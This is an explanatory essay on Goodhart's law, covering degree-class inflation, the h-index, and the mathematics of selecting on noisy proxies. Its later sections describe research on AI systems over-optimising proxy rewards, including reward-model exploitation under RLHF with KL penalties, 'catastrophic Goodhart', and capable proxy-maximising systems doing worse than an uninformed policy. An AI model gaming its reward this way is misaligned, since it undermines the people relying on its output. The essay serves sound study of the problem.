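| First | 15.8% | 37.7% | 28.8% |
| Upper second (2:1) | 51.7% | 46.8% | 48.4% |
| Lower second (2:2) | 28.2% | 13.6% | 19.6% |
| Third | 4.4% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| Chance that only one of two graduates has a 2:1 or better | 44% | 26% | 35% |
| Chance that two graduates have different classes | 63% | 62% | 64% |

Strathern was right about the 2:1, in the sense that the 2:1 threshold now separates fewer graduates. But the four degree classes together separate graduates about as often as they did in 2010–11, because firsts, which used to be rare, have become common and now divide a large group of students who would once all have had 2:1s.

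The pattern also differs from the invented class, where students bunched just above 60. In England the share of 2:1s fell slightly, and all of the growth was in firsts. This looks more like an upward shift of the whole distribution than an effort to clear one threshold, although it would take individual marks to tell whether many students score just above it. The figures also start 13 years after Strathern's lecture, by which time the 2:1 had presumably long been an expectation.

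Separating people is useful only if the differences mean something. Firsts are now less closely linked to school results, which is one sign that they have come to mean less. In 2010–11, students who had entered with three As or better at A-level, the main English school-leaving exams, were five times as likely to get a first as those with three Ds (33.7 per cent against 6.7). By 2023–24 they were less than twice as likely (45.0 per cent against 23.9). The gap may instead have narrowed because universities became better at teaching students who arrive with weak grades, which would be good news. The comparison is also imperfect because teachers had assessed some of the later students' A-levels during the pandemic.

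Results in professional exams suggest that degree classes still carry some information. Legal Cheek's *Latest SQE2 pass rate comes in at 79%* (2026) gives pass rates for the second stage of the exams that qualify solicitors in England and Wales. In July 2026, 85 per cent of first-time candidates with a first passed, against 82 per cent of those with a 2:1 and 68 per cent of those with a 2:2. In April the figures were 92, 83 and 40 per cent. In both sittings, pass rates differed more between a 2:2 and a 2:1 than between a 2:1 and a first, which is the opposite of what Strathern's remark would suggest. But only people who want to be solicitors take the exam, and the swing from 40 to 68 per cent among those with a 2:2 suggests that there were few of them. The figures also don't cover an earlier decade, so they can't show whether either distinction has become less informative.

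### Why the share of firsts rose

The Office for Students estimated what share of the graduates of 2023–24 would have received firsts if universities had gone on awarding degrees as they did in 2010–11. The estimate, from a statistical model that takes account of the university, the subject, and each student's age and qualifications on entry, was 17.7 per cent. The actual share was 28.8 per cent, which leaves 11.1 percentage points unexplained.

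The Office for Students announced this under the headline *Proportion of first class degrees falls for third consecutive year*, adding that modelling could not explain nearly 40 per cent of top grades. "Unexplained" means only that the characteristics in the model don't account for the change, though readers could easily take it to mean that two firsts in five were undeserved. The regulator acknowledges that better teaching could account for the change, and that the model can't capture changes universities made in response to the pandemic. Its earlier release, *Sector-level analysis of degree classifications over time* (2025), overstates the result when it claims that student characteristics explain none of the rise in firsts, since by its own figures they explain 1.9 of the 13 percentage points.

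The same release mentions two other possible causes, changes in assessment and changes in the algorithms that universities use to turn a student's marks into a degree class. Under an algorithm that averages all the marks, a student with marks of 49, 58, 62 and 65 gets 58.5, which is a 2:2. If the university drops each student's lowest mark, the average becomes 61.7 and the same work earns a 2:1.

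The share of firsts rose from 29.4 per cent in 2018–19 to 37.7 per cent two years later, during the pandemic, and fell to 28.8 per cent by 2023–24. This suggests that assessment changed, since students are unlikely to have learned far more while campuses were closed and then quickly lost the ability. BBC News' *Top degrees fall for the first time in a decade* reported that when the fall began, Universities UK, which represents the universities, described them as "rowing back". That suggests universities have some choice about how many firsts they award.

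The slower rise before the pandemic, about two points a year, is harder to explain. Some universities may have been too strict at first. Durham University's *Office for Students degree classification data* (2026) states that around 2010–11 external examiners told the university it could be awarding more firsts. If they were right, some of the unexplained increase corrected that strictness, and Durham's firsts may have become a better guide to quality as they became more common.

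Differences between subjects give some evidence that improvement alone doesn't explain the rise in grades. Pflanz, in *Subject to change* (2026), examined degrees across the United Kingdom from 2015 to 2025. The combined share of firsts and 2:1s rose by more than 10 percentage points in computing, but by less than 3 in highly quantitative sciences. Core modules in maths and physics at leading universities typically base at least 90 per cent of the mark on in-person exams. Computing is also quantitative but relies less on written exams, which Pflanz thinks may explain its larger rise, according to Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation ‘weaker’ in subjects with more in-person exams*. Top grades at A-level, where in-person exams also dominate, rose more slowly than top degree classes.

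If students had become better, the improvement should show in exams too. But Pflanz compared subjects that differ in many ways besides their exams. Top degrees also tended to rise most in subjects that had started with the fewest, so departments may have been moving towards a common standard. Pflanz accepts that better teaching and such convergence may explain part of the difference, though probably not all of it. Easier assessment very likely contributed to the rise in top degrees, but nobody has shown how much of the rest came from students knowing more.

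### The h-index and scientific awards

A measure can also lose its power to discriminate even when there is no threshold for people to bunch around. A scientist has an **h-index** of h if h of their papers have each received at least h citations. Someone whose five papers have 50, 20, 6, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the measure in 2005, and universities and funders now use it in hiring, promotion and grants.

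According to *The Slavery of the h-index*, Hirsch wanted the h-index to distinguish consistently productive researchers from those who had one lucky success. But it can also give a low score to researchers whose influence comes mostly from one important paper. Piotr Chomczynski, who invented a method for isolating RNA that became standard in biology, had more than 65,000 citations but an h-index of only 23, because nearly 93 per cent of the citations were to one paper. The h-index had this flaw before people started to use it, regardless of how that use affected it later.

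Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, tested how well the h-index matched the judgement of other scientists. They took 1,000 of the most cited researchers in each of four fields (biology, computer science, economics and physics) and ranked them twice, once by h-index and once by the number of major awards they had won. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ (tau), which is 1 if both rankings put every pair of scientists in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders, and 0 if they agree and disagree equally often.

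The study's most dramatic result is for physicists in Scopus, one of its two citation databases. Their τ fell from 0.34 in 2010 to 0.00 in 2019, when the h-index did not indicate which of them had won more awards. On average across both databases and all four fields, τ fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019, so the paper's title fits physics better than science as a whole.

Koltun and Hafner connect the decline with growing lists of authors. The highly cited physicists averaged 78 co-authors per paper in 1994 and 952 in 2019. Large research consortia list every member as an author of every paper, and each paper counts in full toward every member's h-index. To correct for this, Koltun and Hafner tested a version called h-frac, which divides each paper's citations by its number of authors before calculating the index.

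Suppose a member of a consortium has 100 papers, each with 100 citations and 1,000 authors, and a theorist has 40 papers, each with 100 citations and two authors. The consortium member has an h-index of 100 and the theorist has one of 40. H-frac divides each paper's citations equally among its authors, so the consortium member's papers count for a tenth of a citation each and the theorist's count for 50. The consortium member therefore has an h-frac of 0, while the theorist's is 40.

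| Average τ with awards | h-index | h-frac |
|---|---|---|
| Awards up to 1989 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Awards up to 2019 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Index in 2004, awards five years later | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Index in 2014, awards five years later | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The h-index failed differently from the 2:1. By 2019, many members of large collaborations had h-indices above 80, while their h-frac was mostly below 20. Physicists' h-indices still varied widely, but much of the variation reflected how many people they published with. This failure is closer to Strathern's later remark about audit than to her remark about degrees.

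Whether the decline is a case of Goodhart's law depends on why the author lists grew. The timing is consistent with Goodhart's law, since the h-index tracked awards in physics well until 2010 and got worse after institutions had adopted it. Scientists also have a motive to add names, because full counting gives every author full credit for a paper, so an extra name doesn't reduce the credit the others receive. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price complained about this in 1981, before the h-index existed, and recommended dividing the credit among the authors.

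But huge experiments need huge teams, and their author lists would probably have grown even if nobody had calculated an h-index. If so, a change in how physicists work broke the relationship, much as the change in banking rules broke Goodhart's. Very large teams can't fully explain the h-index's decline as a measure, though, because the decline persisted when Koltun and Hafner removed everyone who averaged more than 100 co-authors per paper.

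Other measures, such as total citations, also became less closely related to awards. This suggests that the cause lay in the papers themselves rather than in something specific to the h-index. It doesn't rule out targeting, though, because adding names to papers to raise one measure also raises the others. h-frac may have stayed reliable because it counts credit properly, or partly because nobody's career depended on it. If universities adopted it, researchers would have a reason to leave junior colleagues off their papers.

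The awards could also explain the weaker correlation, because they are themselves a proxy for scientific merit. Committees can honour only a few people for a discovery that thousands worked on, and a Nobel Prize in physics goes to at most three. As more physics comes from large teams, prizes will leave out more contributors, so even a perfect measure of contribution would correlate less with prizes. The study establishes that the h-index and awards correlate less than they used to, but it had no comparison group of scientists whose employers ignored the h-index, so it can't show that using the measure caused the decline.

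### When a less informative measure is still worth having

The main reply to Strathern is that people also set targets to improve performance, and may accept a less informative measure in return. A driving licence doesn't show which of two drivers is better, but it doesn't need to, because the test is meant to get every driver above a minimum standard. In the invented class, expecting students to get a 2:1 raised average knowledge by 7.5 points. A university that cares mostly about what its students learn should prefer the second year to the first, even if employers then have to set their own tests.

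Some of the harm falls on the strongest students. One of the two best in the class was unlucky and got 67. Before the change, that student shared a degree class with one other person, and afterwards with six, all of whom knew less. Employers who want the best graduates may then rely more on interviews or personal contacts, which can be worse guides than a coarse grade. Even The American Interest's *The Costs of Accountability* (2015), an attack on the culture of measurement, grants that standardised measures often lead to better decisions than personal experience does.

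A university could keep the grade useful for distinguishing between students by giving firsts to the top 15 per cent every year. But the share of firsts would then stay at 15 per cent even if every student learned more.

The reply works only if performance has risen, and a rising share of good grades can't establish that. According to the Office for Students, 9.8 per cent of 2023–24 graduates, about 27,000 people, had a first or 2:1 that its model doesn't explain. A less informative 2:1 is probably worth it if these graduates know more than similar students did in 2010–11, but otherwise employers have lost information with no gain in learning. Pflanz recommends that samples of final-year students at different universities sit the same test, an outside check much like the national tests that exposed the exaggerated gains in Texas. Repeating it every few years with questions of the same difficulty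 could show whether graduates know more than their predecessors.

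## Why selecting on a noisy proxy disappoints even when nobody reacts

A measure can disappoint without anyone changing how much they know, as students do when they aim for a 2:1, or changing what the measure records, as research teams do to citation counts when they grow. The university that admitted only Finn got a pupil who knew less than his score suggested, because whoever picks the highest score tends to pick a lucky one. Such selection usually still helps. But if very large discrepancies between the measure and what it stands for are common enough, selecting harder can lose most of what milder selection gained.

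### Four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant call Finn's case the **regressional** variant of Goodhart's law, in which selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. They consider it the most fundamental of four variants because it affects every imperfect measure.

In the **extremal** variant, high values of the proxy come from conditions in which the usual relationship no longer holds. An instrument for measuring wind may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. An engineer who has learned how storm damage rises with measured wind speed will then underestimate the damage at the top of the scale. The same problem can arise with an accurate instrument if the fitted model is too simple. Suppose x bags of fertiliser add 10x − x² sacks to a field's harvest. Among fields that got up to one bag, the gain is close to a straight line, at nine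 or ten sacks per bag. A buyer who uses that line to choose fields will prefer one that got ten bags, even though the fertiliser added nothing to its harvest.

The **causal** variant covers interventions, such as building so many windmills that they slow the wind, and the **adversarial** variant covers people with other aims, such as the cobra breeders.

An adversary can distort selection on a proxy without being rewarded for it. Suppose an employer plans to hire the applicants with the best test scores, which reflect ability plus test-taking skill. The agency that draws up the shortlist wants its friends to get the jobs, so it picks friends with strong test-taking skills and strangers with weak ones. Even if the list includes plenty of both groups and the employer applies the test honestly, most of the people hired will be the agency's friends. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of this,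 the agency selects for its own goal multiplied by the part of the score unrelated to the employer's goal.

The regressional and extremal variants can arise from selection alone, and simple distributions are enough to work out how bad they get.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose that the goal and the discrepancy each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that they are **independent**, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. The proxy is their sum, and its correlation with the goal is 1/√2, or 0.71. Because the two parts have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any score:

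E[G | M = m] = m/2

The table shows what happens as a decision-maker selects a smaller and smaller share of options by M.

| Share selected | Average M | Average G | Correlation inside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.01% | 5.60 | 2.80 | 0.22 |
| Top one in a million | 7.00 | 3.50 | 0.19 |

Anyone who reads M as the goal will get, on average, half of what they expect. If these were test scores and the top 1 per cent took a second test, with luck independent of the first, their average would drop from 3.77 to 1.88. Statisticians call this **regression to the mean**. A school that gave its top scorers extra lessons between the two tests might wrongly conclude that the lessons had harmed them.

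The correlation falls because selection removes most of the variation in M but leaves the luck. Let v be the share of the variance of M that remains inside the selected group. Let ε (epsilon) be the **noise ratio**, the standard deviation of the discrepancy divided by that of the goal. For normal distributions,

correlation inside the group = √(v / (v + ε²))

Here ε is 1. With everyone included, v is 1 and the correlation is 0.71. In the top 1 per cent, v falls to about 0.097 and the correlation to 0.30. The eight students who all aimed for a 2:1 showed the same effect, though effort rather than selection had made them alike.

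As in the invented class, the measure weakens, but stricter selection still raises the average goal, though slowly. Going from the top 1 per cent to the top one in a million takes 10,000 times as many candidates and raises the average goal by only 1.6.

A decision-maker who knows the noise ratio can correct for the disappointment by dividing each score by 1 + ε². This can change the ranking only if the options have different noise ratios. For example, an applicant who scores 3 on a test with a noise ratio of 1 has an expected goal value of 1.5. An applicant who scores 2.5 on a more careful test, with a noise ratio of 0.5, has an expected goal value of 2 and is the better choice.

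El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out how the correlation behaves under extreme selection. For normal distributions, if α (alpha) is the share selected, it shrinks roughly in proportion to

1 / (ε × √(2 ln(1/α)))

The correlation inside the selected group goes to zero extremely slowly as α shrinks. They reckon that a decision-maker is essentially fine as long as α is larger than about exp(−1/(2ε²)). With a noise ratio of a quarter (an overall correlation of 0.97), that limit is one option in 3,000, and the correlation inside the group is still about 0.7 there. With a noise ratio of a tenth, the limit is far smaller than one in a trillion.

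### When the goal levels off or falls back

Normal distributions are an unusually favorable case, because very large discrepancies almost never occur in them. Two examples with a different goal and other kinds of discrepancy show how much this matters. Suppose the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so a randomly chosen option has an expected goal of 0.5. The discrepancy is independent of the goal and has a standard deviation of 0.1, so M and G have a correlation of 0.94, which most people would consider excellent for a proxy.

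In the first example the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution with a rate of 10, which means that the chance of a discrepancy above x is e^(−10x). In the second it follows a power law, and for any x above 0.115 the chance is

(0.115 / x)³

A power law has a **heavy tail**, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. A discrepancy of 2 has a probability of about one in 500 million under the exponential distribution and one in 5,000 under the power law.

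| Share selected by M | Average G, exponential discrepancy | Average G, power-law discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 50% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Top 10% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Top 1% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Top one in a million | 0.90 | 0.52 |

The two proxies give indistinguishable results as selection becomes stricter, down to the top 10 per cent. Beyond that point, one proxy produces no further improvement, and with the other, nearly all the earlier improvement disappears.

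The reason lies in how much a good option's head start is worth. To reach a threshold of 10, an option with a goal of 1 needs a discrepancy of at least 9, and an option with a goal of 0 needs one of at least 10. Under the exponential distribution, the good option is e¹⁰ or about 22,000 times as likely to make it. This ratio is the same at every threshold above 1, so the average goal settles at 0.90 and stays there. Under the power law, the good option is only (10/9)³ or 1.37 times as likely to make it. As the threshold rises further, the ratio approaches 1, and in the end selection by M is no better than a lottery. For this power law the average goal above a threshold m has a simple formula, which holds once m exceeds 1.115:

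E[G | M ≥ m] = m / (2m − 1)

At a threshold of 2 the average goal is 0.67, at 10 it is 0.53, and it approaches 0.5 as m grows.

The second example is regressional, because the discrepancy alone causes the failure, but it also looks extremal to anyone who has seen only ordinary scores. Options that score 0.6 have an average goal value of 0.43, and options that score 1 have an average of 0.83, so the goal rises one for one with the score. If that line continued, options that score 2 would average 1.83, which is impossible. They actually average 0.71. The process that generates the scores is the same at the top, but the straight line describes only the lower range well.

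El-Mhamdi and Hoang define two forms of the law by the correlation inside the selected group. In the **weak** form the correlation goes to zero, so further optimisation is useless, and in the **strong** form it becomes negative. The exponential example is weak, while the power-law example is strong, with a correlation of about −0.23 among the top 1 per cent. The correlation becomes negative because a power-law discrepancy that exceeds some large value usually exceeds it by a wide margin, and the margin grows with the value. At a threshold of 2, selected options with a goal value of 0 have an average score of 3 and those with a goal value of 1 have an average score of 2.5, so the worst options in the group tend to have the best scores.

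They proved this for any power law whose density falls as x^(−β) with β (beta) above 3 (leaving out β = 4 for technical reasons, although the same result holds there). Some of their constants need correcting, because the preprint takes the variance of the uniform goal to be 1 when it is 1/12. Its approximation for the level at which the goal settles in the exponential case is 1 − ε√12. The noise ratio in this example is 0.35, so that formula gives −0.2, which a goal between 0 and 1 can't reach. With the right variance, the level is about 1 − ε/√12, or 0.90. In the power-law case, the corrected correlation under extreme selection is approximately

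−α^(1/(β−1)) / ((β − 2) × ε)

The correlation thus rises from negative values back to zero as α shrinks. By then the average value of the goal is already close to that of a random choice, so it can fall little further.

The corrections do not affect the theorems, but they soften some of the practical advice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a smaller share than ε can be counterproductive. Under that rule, a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 should not be used to pick fewer than about half of the candidates, and picking the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. In the power-law example, the rule would mean stopping at the top 35 per cent, where the average goal is 0.82. The best place to stop is near the top 9 per cent, where the average is 0.91. The rule is sensible as a rough warning, but following it exactly in this example would lose a good part of the benefit.

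### Tails of the goal, and a way to tame the discrepancy

The effect of selection also depends on the goal's tail. If the goal and the discrepancy both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, an enormous M is almost certainly due to an enormous G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the correlation between M and G inside the selected group then approaches 1, so the measure improves as selection gets stricter. A venture capitalist looking for the rare company that grows a thousandfold may be in this position. If the discrepancy has the heavier tail, the correlation eventually turns negative, but this can require extremely strict selection. In one of their examples, with a noise ratio of 1/256, it happened only at about the top one in four million.

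*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved more general results about how the average goal changes as the selection threshold rises, again for an independent discrepancy. If the discrepancy is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense than usual and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average goal returns to its unselected value. If the discrepancy's tail falls off faster than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal rises without limit. An exponential discrepancy falls between these two cases. For example, with a normal goal and an exponential discrepancy of rate 1, the average goal levels off one standard deviation above its unselected value.

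These theorems also help with a puzzle that El-Mhamdi and Hoang left open. In their numerical calculations with a uniform goal and a log-normal discrepancy (one whose logarithm is normally distributed), the average goal rose, fell and then rose again to a new high. They warned that the computations might be unreliable. A log-normal distribution satisfies the conditions of Kwa and colleagues' first theorem, so even if the second rise is real, the average goal must eventually fall back to 0.5.

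Combining several measures can help, but the method matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that an average of independent measures has smaller errors than any one of them, yet inherits the heaviest tail among them. They recommend methods from robust statistics, which deals with extreme errors. The median is a simple example. Suppose three independent judges have discrepancies that follow the power law above, and that each discrepancy exceeds some large value once in a million cases. The average of the three exceeds that value about once in nine million cases, because a single discrepancy three times as large is enough. The median exceeds it only if at least two of the discrepancies do, which happens about three times in a trillion. The median still has a power-law tail, though a much lighter one, so using it postpones the decline but doesn't prevent it. The benefit also depends on the judges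 making independent mistakes.

The tail is hard to estimate in practice. It consists of rare events, so a sample of a few hundred options may not contain any, and observing a discrepancy requires measuring the goal.

### Harmful compared with what?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the strong form as harmful to the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which summarises this work, calls optimisation in that regime "actively harmful". Both mean that further selection gives a worse result on the goal than milder selection did. In the power-law example, picking the top 0.01 per cent is much worse than picking the top 10 per cent, but still better than picking at random.

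As long as the discrepancy is independent of the goal, selecting on the proxy can't do worse on average than choosing at random, however heavy the discrepancy's tail is. An option that scores higher on the goal needs a smaller discrepancy to reach any given threshold, so it is at least as likely to be selected. If someone deciding whether to use a proxy has good grounds for believing in independence, the worst outcome is wasted effort and money, including what they spent measuring the candidates.

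Independence is a strong assumption, however. In the example of wind instruments, the discrepancy depends on the wind itself.

### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption in two settings. In the first, goal and discrepancy are both normal and may be correlated with each other. Write a for the variance of the goal, b for the variance of the discrepancy and c for their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. For a high threshold m,

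E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They proved that if the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the average goal rises without limit, although the correlation inside the group goes to zero. They call this the **benign** form of Goodhart's law. The condition on the variances guarantees that a + c is positive, meaning that M and G correlate positively before selection. So with normal distributions, if the proxy starts out positively correlated with the goal, selecting harder on it always raises the average goal.

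Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that a negative covariance is good for the goal and a positive one bad. This holds for a fixed threshold, but can reverse when a fixed share of options is selected, as when a university has a fixed number of places. Suppose the goal has a variance of 1 and the discrepancy a variance of 0.25. With a covariance of −0.25, 0 or 0.25, the multiplier in the formula is 1, 0.8 or 0.71. But a positive covariance also spreads the scores out, so the threshold that admits 1 per cent of options is higher. The average goal of the top 1 per cent is 2.31, 2.38 and 2.52 respectively.

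Their second setting shows that selection can do worse than no selection. The goal follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The discrepancy follows a power law overall, but large discrepancies come mostly from options with a very small goal. As the threshold rises, the average goal among the selected options falls toward zero, its lowest possible value. In a version where the chance of a discrepancy above x is 1/x², about one option in 400 passes a threshold of 20, and the average goal of those options is about 1/400, compared with 1 for a random choice.

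According to Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal falls faster when the discrepancy's tail is lighter, but this too holds only for a fixed threshold. In their model, the average goal of the selected options roughly equals the share selected, whatever the tail. A lighter tail means that fewer options pass a given threshold.

A sceptic could object that nobody would adopt this proxy in the first place. In the same version, options with a goal value of 0.1 have an average score of about 3.1, while those with a goal value of 1 average only about 2.4. The proxy is therefore misleading even without heavy selection, and anyone who checked a sample of ordinary options would probably notice. The example proves that the earlier theorems need the independence assumption, but it doesn't show that a proxy which looks good can behave this badly.

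El-Mhamdi and Hoang have a more extreme example. For every value of the goal, the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance, so a routine check for bias would find nothing. But the discrepancy has a heavier tail where the goal is worse, and they proved that this makes the average goal among selected cases fall towards minus infinity as the selection threshold rises. A rough calculation suggests that the fall is extremely slow. For the typical goal to drop to −9, from an unselected average of −1, the threshold would have to be about 10⁴³ times the usual size of the discrepancy. No real selection process comes near this, so the theorem is better read as a proof that the average has no lower limit than as a forecast of what selection will do in practice.

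Their simulation of a content recommender is more realistic. A user prefers content near some point on a scale, but everything the user has already seen pulls that preference along. The designers know the original preference but underestimate the pull. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 versions of the recommendation algorithm and scored each one twice, using the designers' model (M) and using the true strength of the pull (G). M and G had a correlation of 0.8 across all versions. The highest G was 56,539, but the version with the highest M had a G of only 986. They don't report the average G, so it isn't clear whether the designers would have done better by choosing a version at random.

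Selection can fail even with an unbiased, light-tailed discrepancy if the discrepancy depends on the goal. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Options with a goal value between −1 and 1 get a normal discrepancy with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are measured perfectly. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options with lucky measurements, because exceptional goal values are rarer than large errors. The goal averages 0.74 among options that score above 1 and 0.32 among those that score above 4. Kwa and colleagues state that this average tends to 0 as the threshold rises, but it climbs back towards 1, since a normal discrepancy still favours options at the upper edge of the mediocre group. Their point still holds, because the average approaches only 1, whereas it would rise without limit if the normal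 discrepancy were independent of the goal.

The two preprints by El-Mhamdi and his colleagues use "strong" and "weak" differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the law strong only if the goal's average value goes to its minimum, and weak if it stays some way below its maximum.

| Goal and discrepancy | Average goal under extreme selection | Term in El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Term in Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
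| Normal and normal | Rises without limit | Weak | Benign |
| Uniform and exponential, independent | Levels off at 0.90 | Weak | Weak |
| Uniform and power law, independent | Peaks, then returns to 0.5, the level of a random choice | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential, with a power law that depends on it | Falls to 0, from 1 for a random choice | Not covered | Strong |

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) applies the stricter baseline to an AI system that maximises a proxy reward. In its model, a sufficiently capable system does worse than one following an uninformed policy, unless the proxy is specified with an astronomical number of bits. A less capable system can do better than the uninformed policy, a result the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law". For any amount of information, there is a proxy that improves on the existing situation, provided that the system's capabilities are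 limited enough. Proxies that omit part of the goal can have similar effects for a different reason.

### Penalties for straying from a starting model

Training a model can also apply optimisation pressure, as picking from a fixed list does. Developers of language models often use **reinforcement learning from human feedback**, which starts from a base model that has learned to predict text. They train a reward model to predict human judgements of answers, then adjust the base model so that its answers get higher rewards. The reward is the proxy M, and the real quality of the answers is the goal G.

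Because the reward model is least reliable on unfamiliar answers, developers usually penalise the trained model for moving far from the base model. The usual yardstick is the **Kullback–Leibler divergence**, or KL divergence. If the trained model gives answer x with probability P(x) and the base model with probability Q(x), the divergence is

KL = sum over all answers of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

It is zero when the two models behave identically. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If a model used to give some answer once in 1,000 times and now gives it once in 10, with its other answers in the same proportions as before, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Training then maximises

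average reward − β × KL

where β now stands for the strength of the penalty. Many developers hope that a strong enough penalty keeps the model in territory where the reward can be trusted.

Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can't guarantee this if rewards have a heavy tail. Their proof uses a model that behaves almost exactly like the base model but occasionally produces an answer with an enormous reward. Suppose the base model's answers have a reward above t with probability 1/t³. The table shows two ways to make answers with enormous rewards more frequent.

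| Jackpot | Frequency in the base model | Frequency after training | KL divergence | Rise in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward above 10,000 | One in 10¹² | One in 1,000 | 0.020 nats | 15 |
| Reward above 1,000,000 | One in 10¹⁸ | One in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 15 |

As the jackpot becomes rarer and larger, the same rise in average reward requires less divergence, and the amount required can be made arbitrarily small. With normally distributed rewards (standard deviation 1), a divergence of 0.020 nats can raise the average by at most 0.2, and raising it by 15 requires at least 112 nats.

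If the goal has a light tail, a small divergence also means that the goal's average value hardly changes. The model then earns a very high average reward, but its answers are on average no better than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this **catastrophic Goodhart**. The word "catastrophic" is a little misleading, since the model does no worse than it would have with no training at all.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. In the first row of the table, the base model would produce a jackpot only once in a trillion answers, so training on sampled answers might never include one. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think it more likely that the reward and the divergence will both grow, in which case the goal may improve. They worry more about developers who adjust the penalty to hold the divergence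 at a fixed value, as some do. Once rewards are very large, they argue, a model can raise them further by making its jackpots bigger and offset the added divergence by letting ordinary answers get worse. They based this argument on a toy model and did not prove it.

Training on the proxy works much better if the goal and the discrepancy are independent and both have light tails. The best model under the penalty is the base model with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(M/β) and then rescaled. Since M is the sum of the goal G and the discrepancy, this multiplies the probability by both e^(G/β) and e^(discrepancy/β), so training raises both. If both are standard normal, the average goal is 1/β, and halving β doubles it. Kwa and colleagues proved that under their assumptions the goal rises without limit as the penalty shrinks to zero.

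### How heavy are the tails of reward models?

Whether the bad case can arise in practice depends on how heavy-tailed the scores of real reward models are. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. The small model's scores for random strings of tokens also looked normal. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were ambiguous, because one plot contained an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail while another test was consistent with a light one. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the scores for Llama's texts because real training starts from a language model, not from random strings.

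Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also used a search method devised for attacks on chatbots to look for strings with very high rewards. The best string it found had a reward of 2.24. A model that produced this string 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaved like Llama, would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise its average reward by only 0.026. It would do much better to use the same divergence to restrict itself to the best-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary answers. The strings found by the search were too improbable, and their rewards too modest, to raise the average reward much without a large divergence.

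The evidence is reassuring but limited to two models that were small by 2024 standards. No search can cover all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. A light-tailed reward also doesn't strictly imply a light-tailed discrepancy, because extreme values of the goal and the discrepancy could cancel out, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. Future systems may get their rewards from sources with heavier tails, such as profits from trading.

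If the tails were light and the discrepancy were independent of the goal, the theorem would rule out any decline in quality from training too hard on a reward model. But researchers at OpenAI had already measured such a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the discrepancy depends on the goal, since answers that exploit a reward model's mistakes may also have features that people dislike. They acknowledge other possibilities, including that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones they tested. If they are right about dependence, measuring a reward model's tail is not enough to show that it is safe to optimise.

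Developers can remove a heavy tail by capping the reward for any single answer. Researchers who train systems on Atari games routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1. But a cap also changes the proxy. Financial returns really do have heavy tails, and a trading system whose penalty stops growing at a fixed loss has no more reason to avoid a loss a hundred times larger than one at that limit.

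## When a proxy leaves out part of the goal

A proxy can fail because of noise alone, but most proxies also leave out part of what a person wants, often because that part is hard to measure. Someone who pushes such a proxy up may take time, money or attention away from whatever it leaves out.

### Rewarding A while hoping for B

Kerr (1975), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, collected examples from universities, armies and companies. Universities hope that professors will teach well but reward them mostly for research. American soldiers in the Second World War went home when their side had won, but in Vietnam they went home after a fixed tour, whatever the state of the war. Kerr thought this gave them a reason to get through the tour rather than to win. The updated version, Kerr (1995), opens by observing that most organisms find out which activities bring rewards and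 then do those, or pretend to, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded".

Kerr's title presents the mismatch as a mistake, but Boettger and Greer (1994) replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that it is often sensible, because modern organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals. One of their examples is a police department, whose everyday goals may call for something close to social work.

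### How much to pay for the measured task

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker who divides her effort between a task her employer can measure and one the employer can't. A teacher, for instance, can spend time on skills a test covers or on curiosity and original thinking.

Suppose a teacher would willingly work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides them. Her pupils need both kinds of teaching, so that

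benefit = √(tested hours × untested hours)

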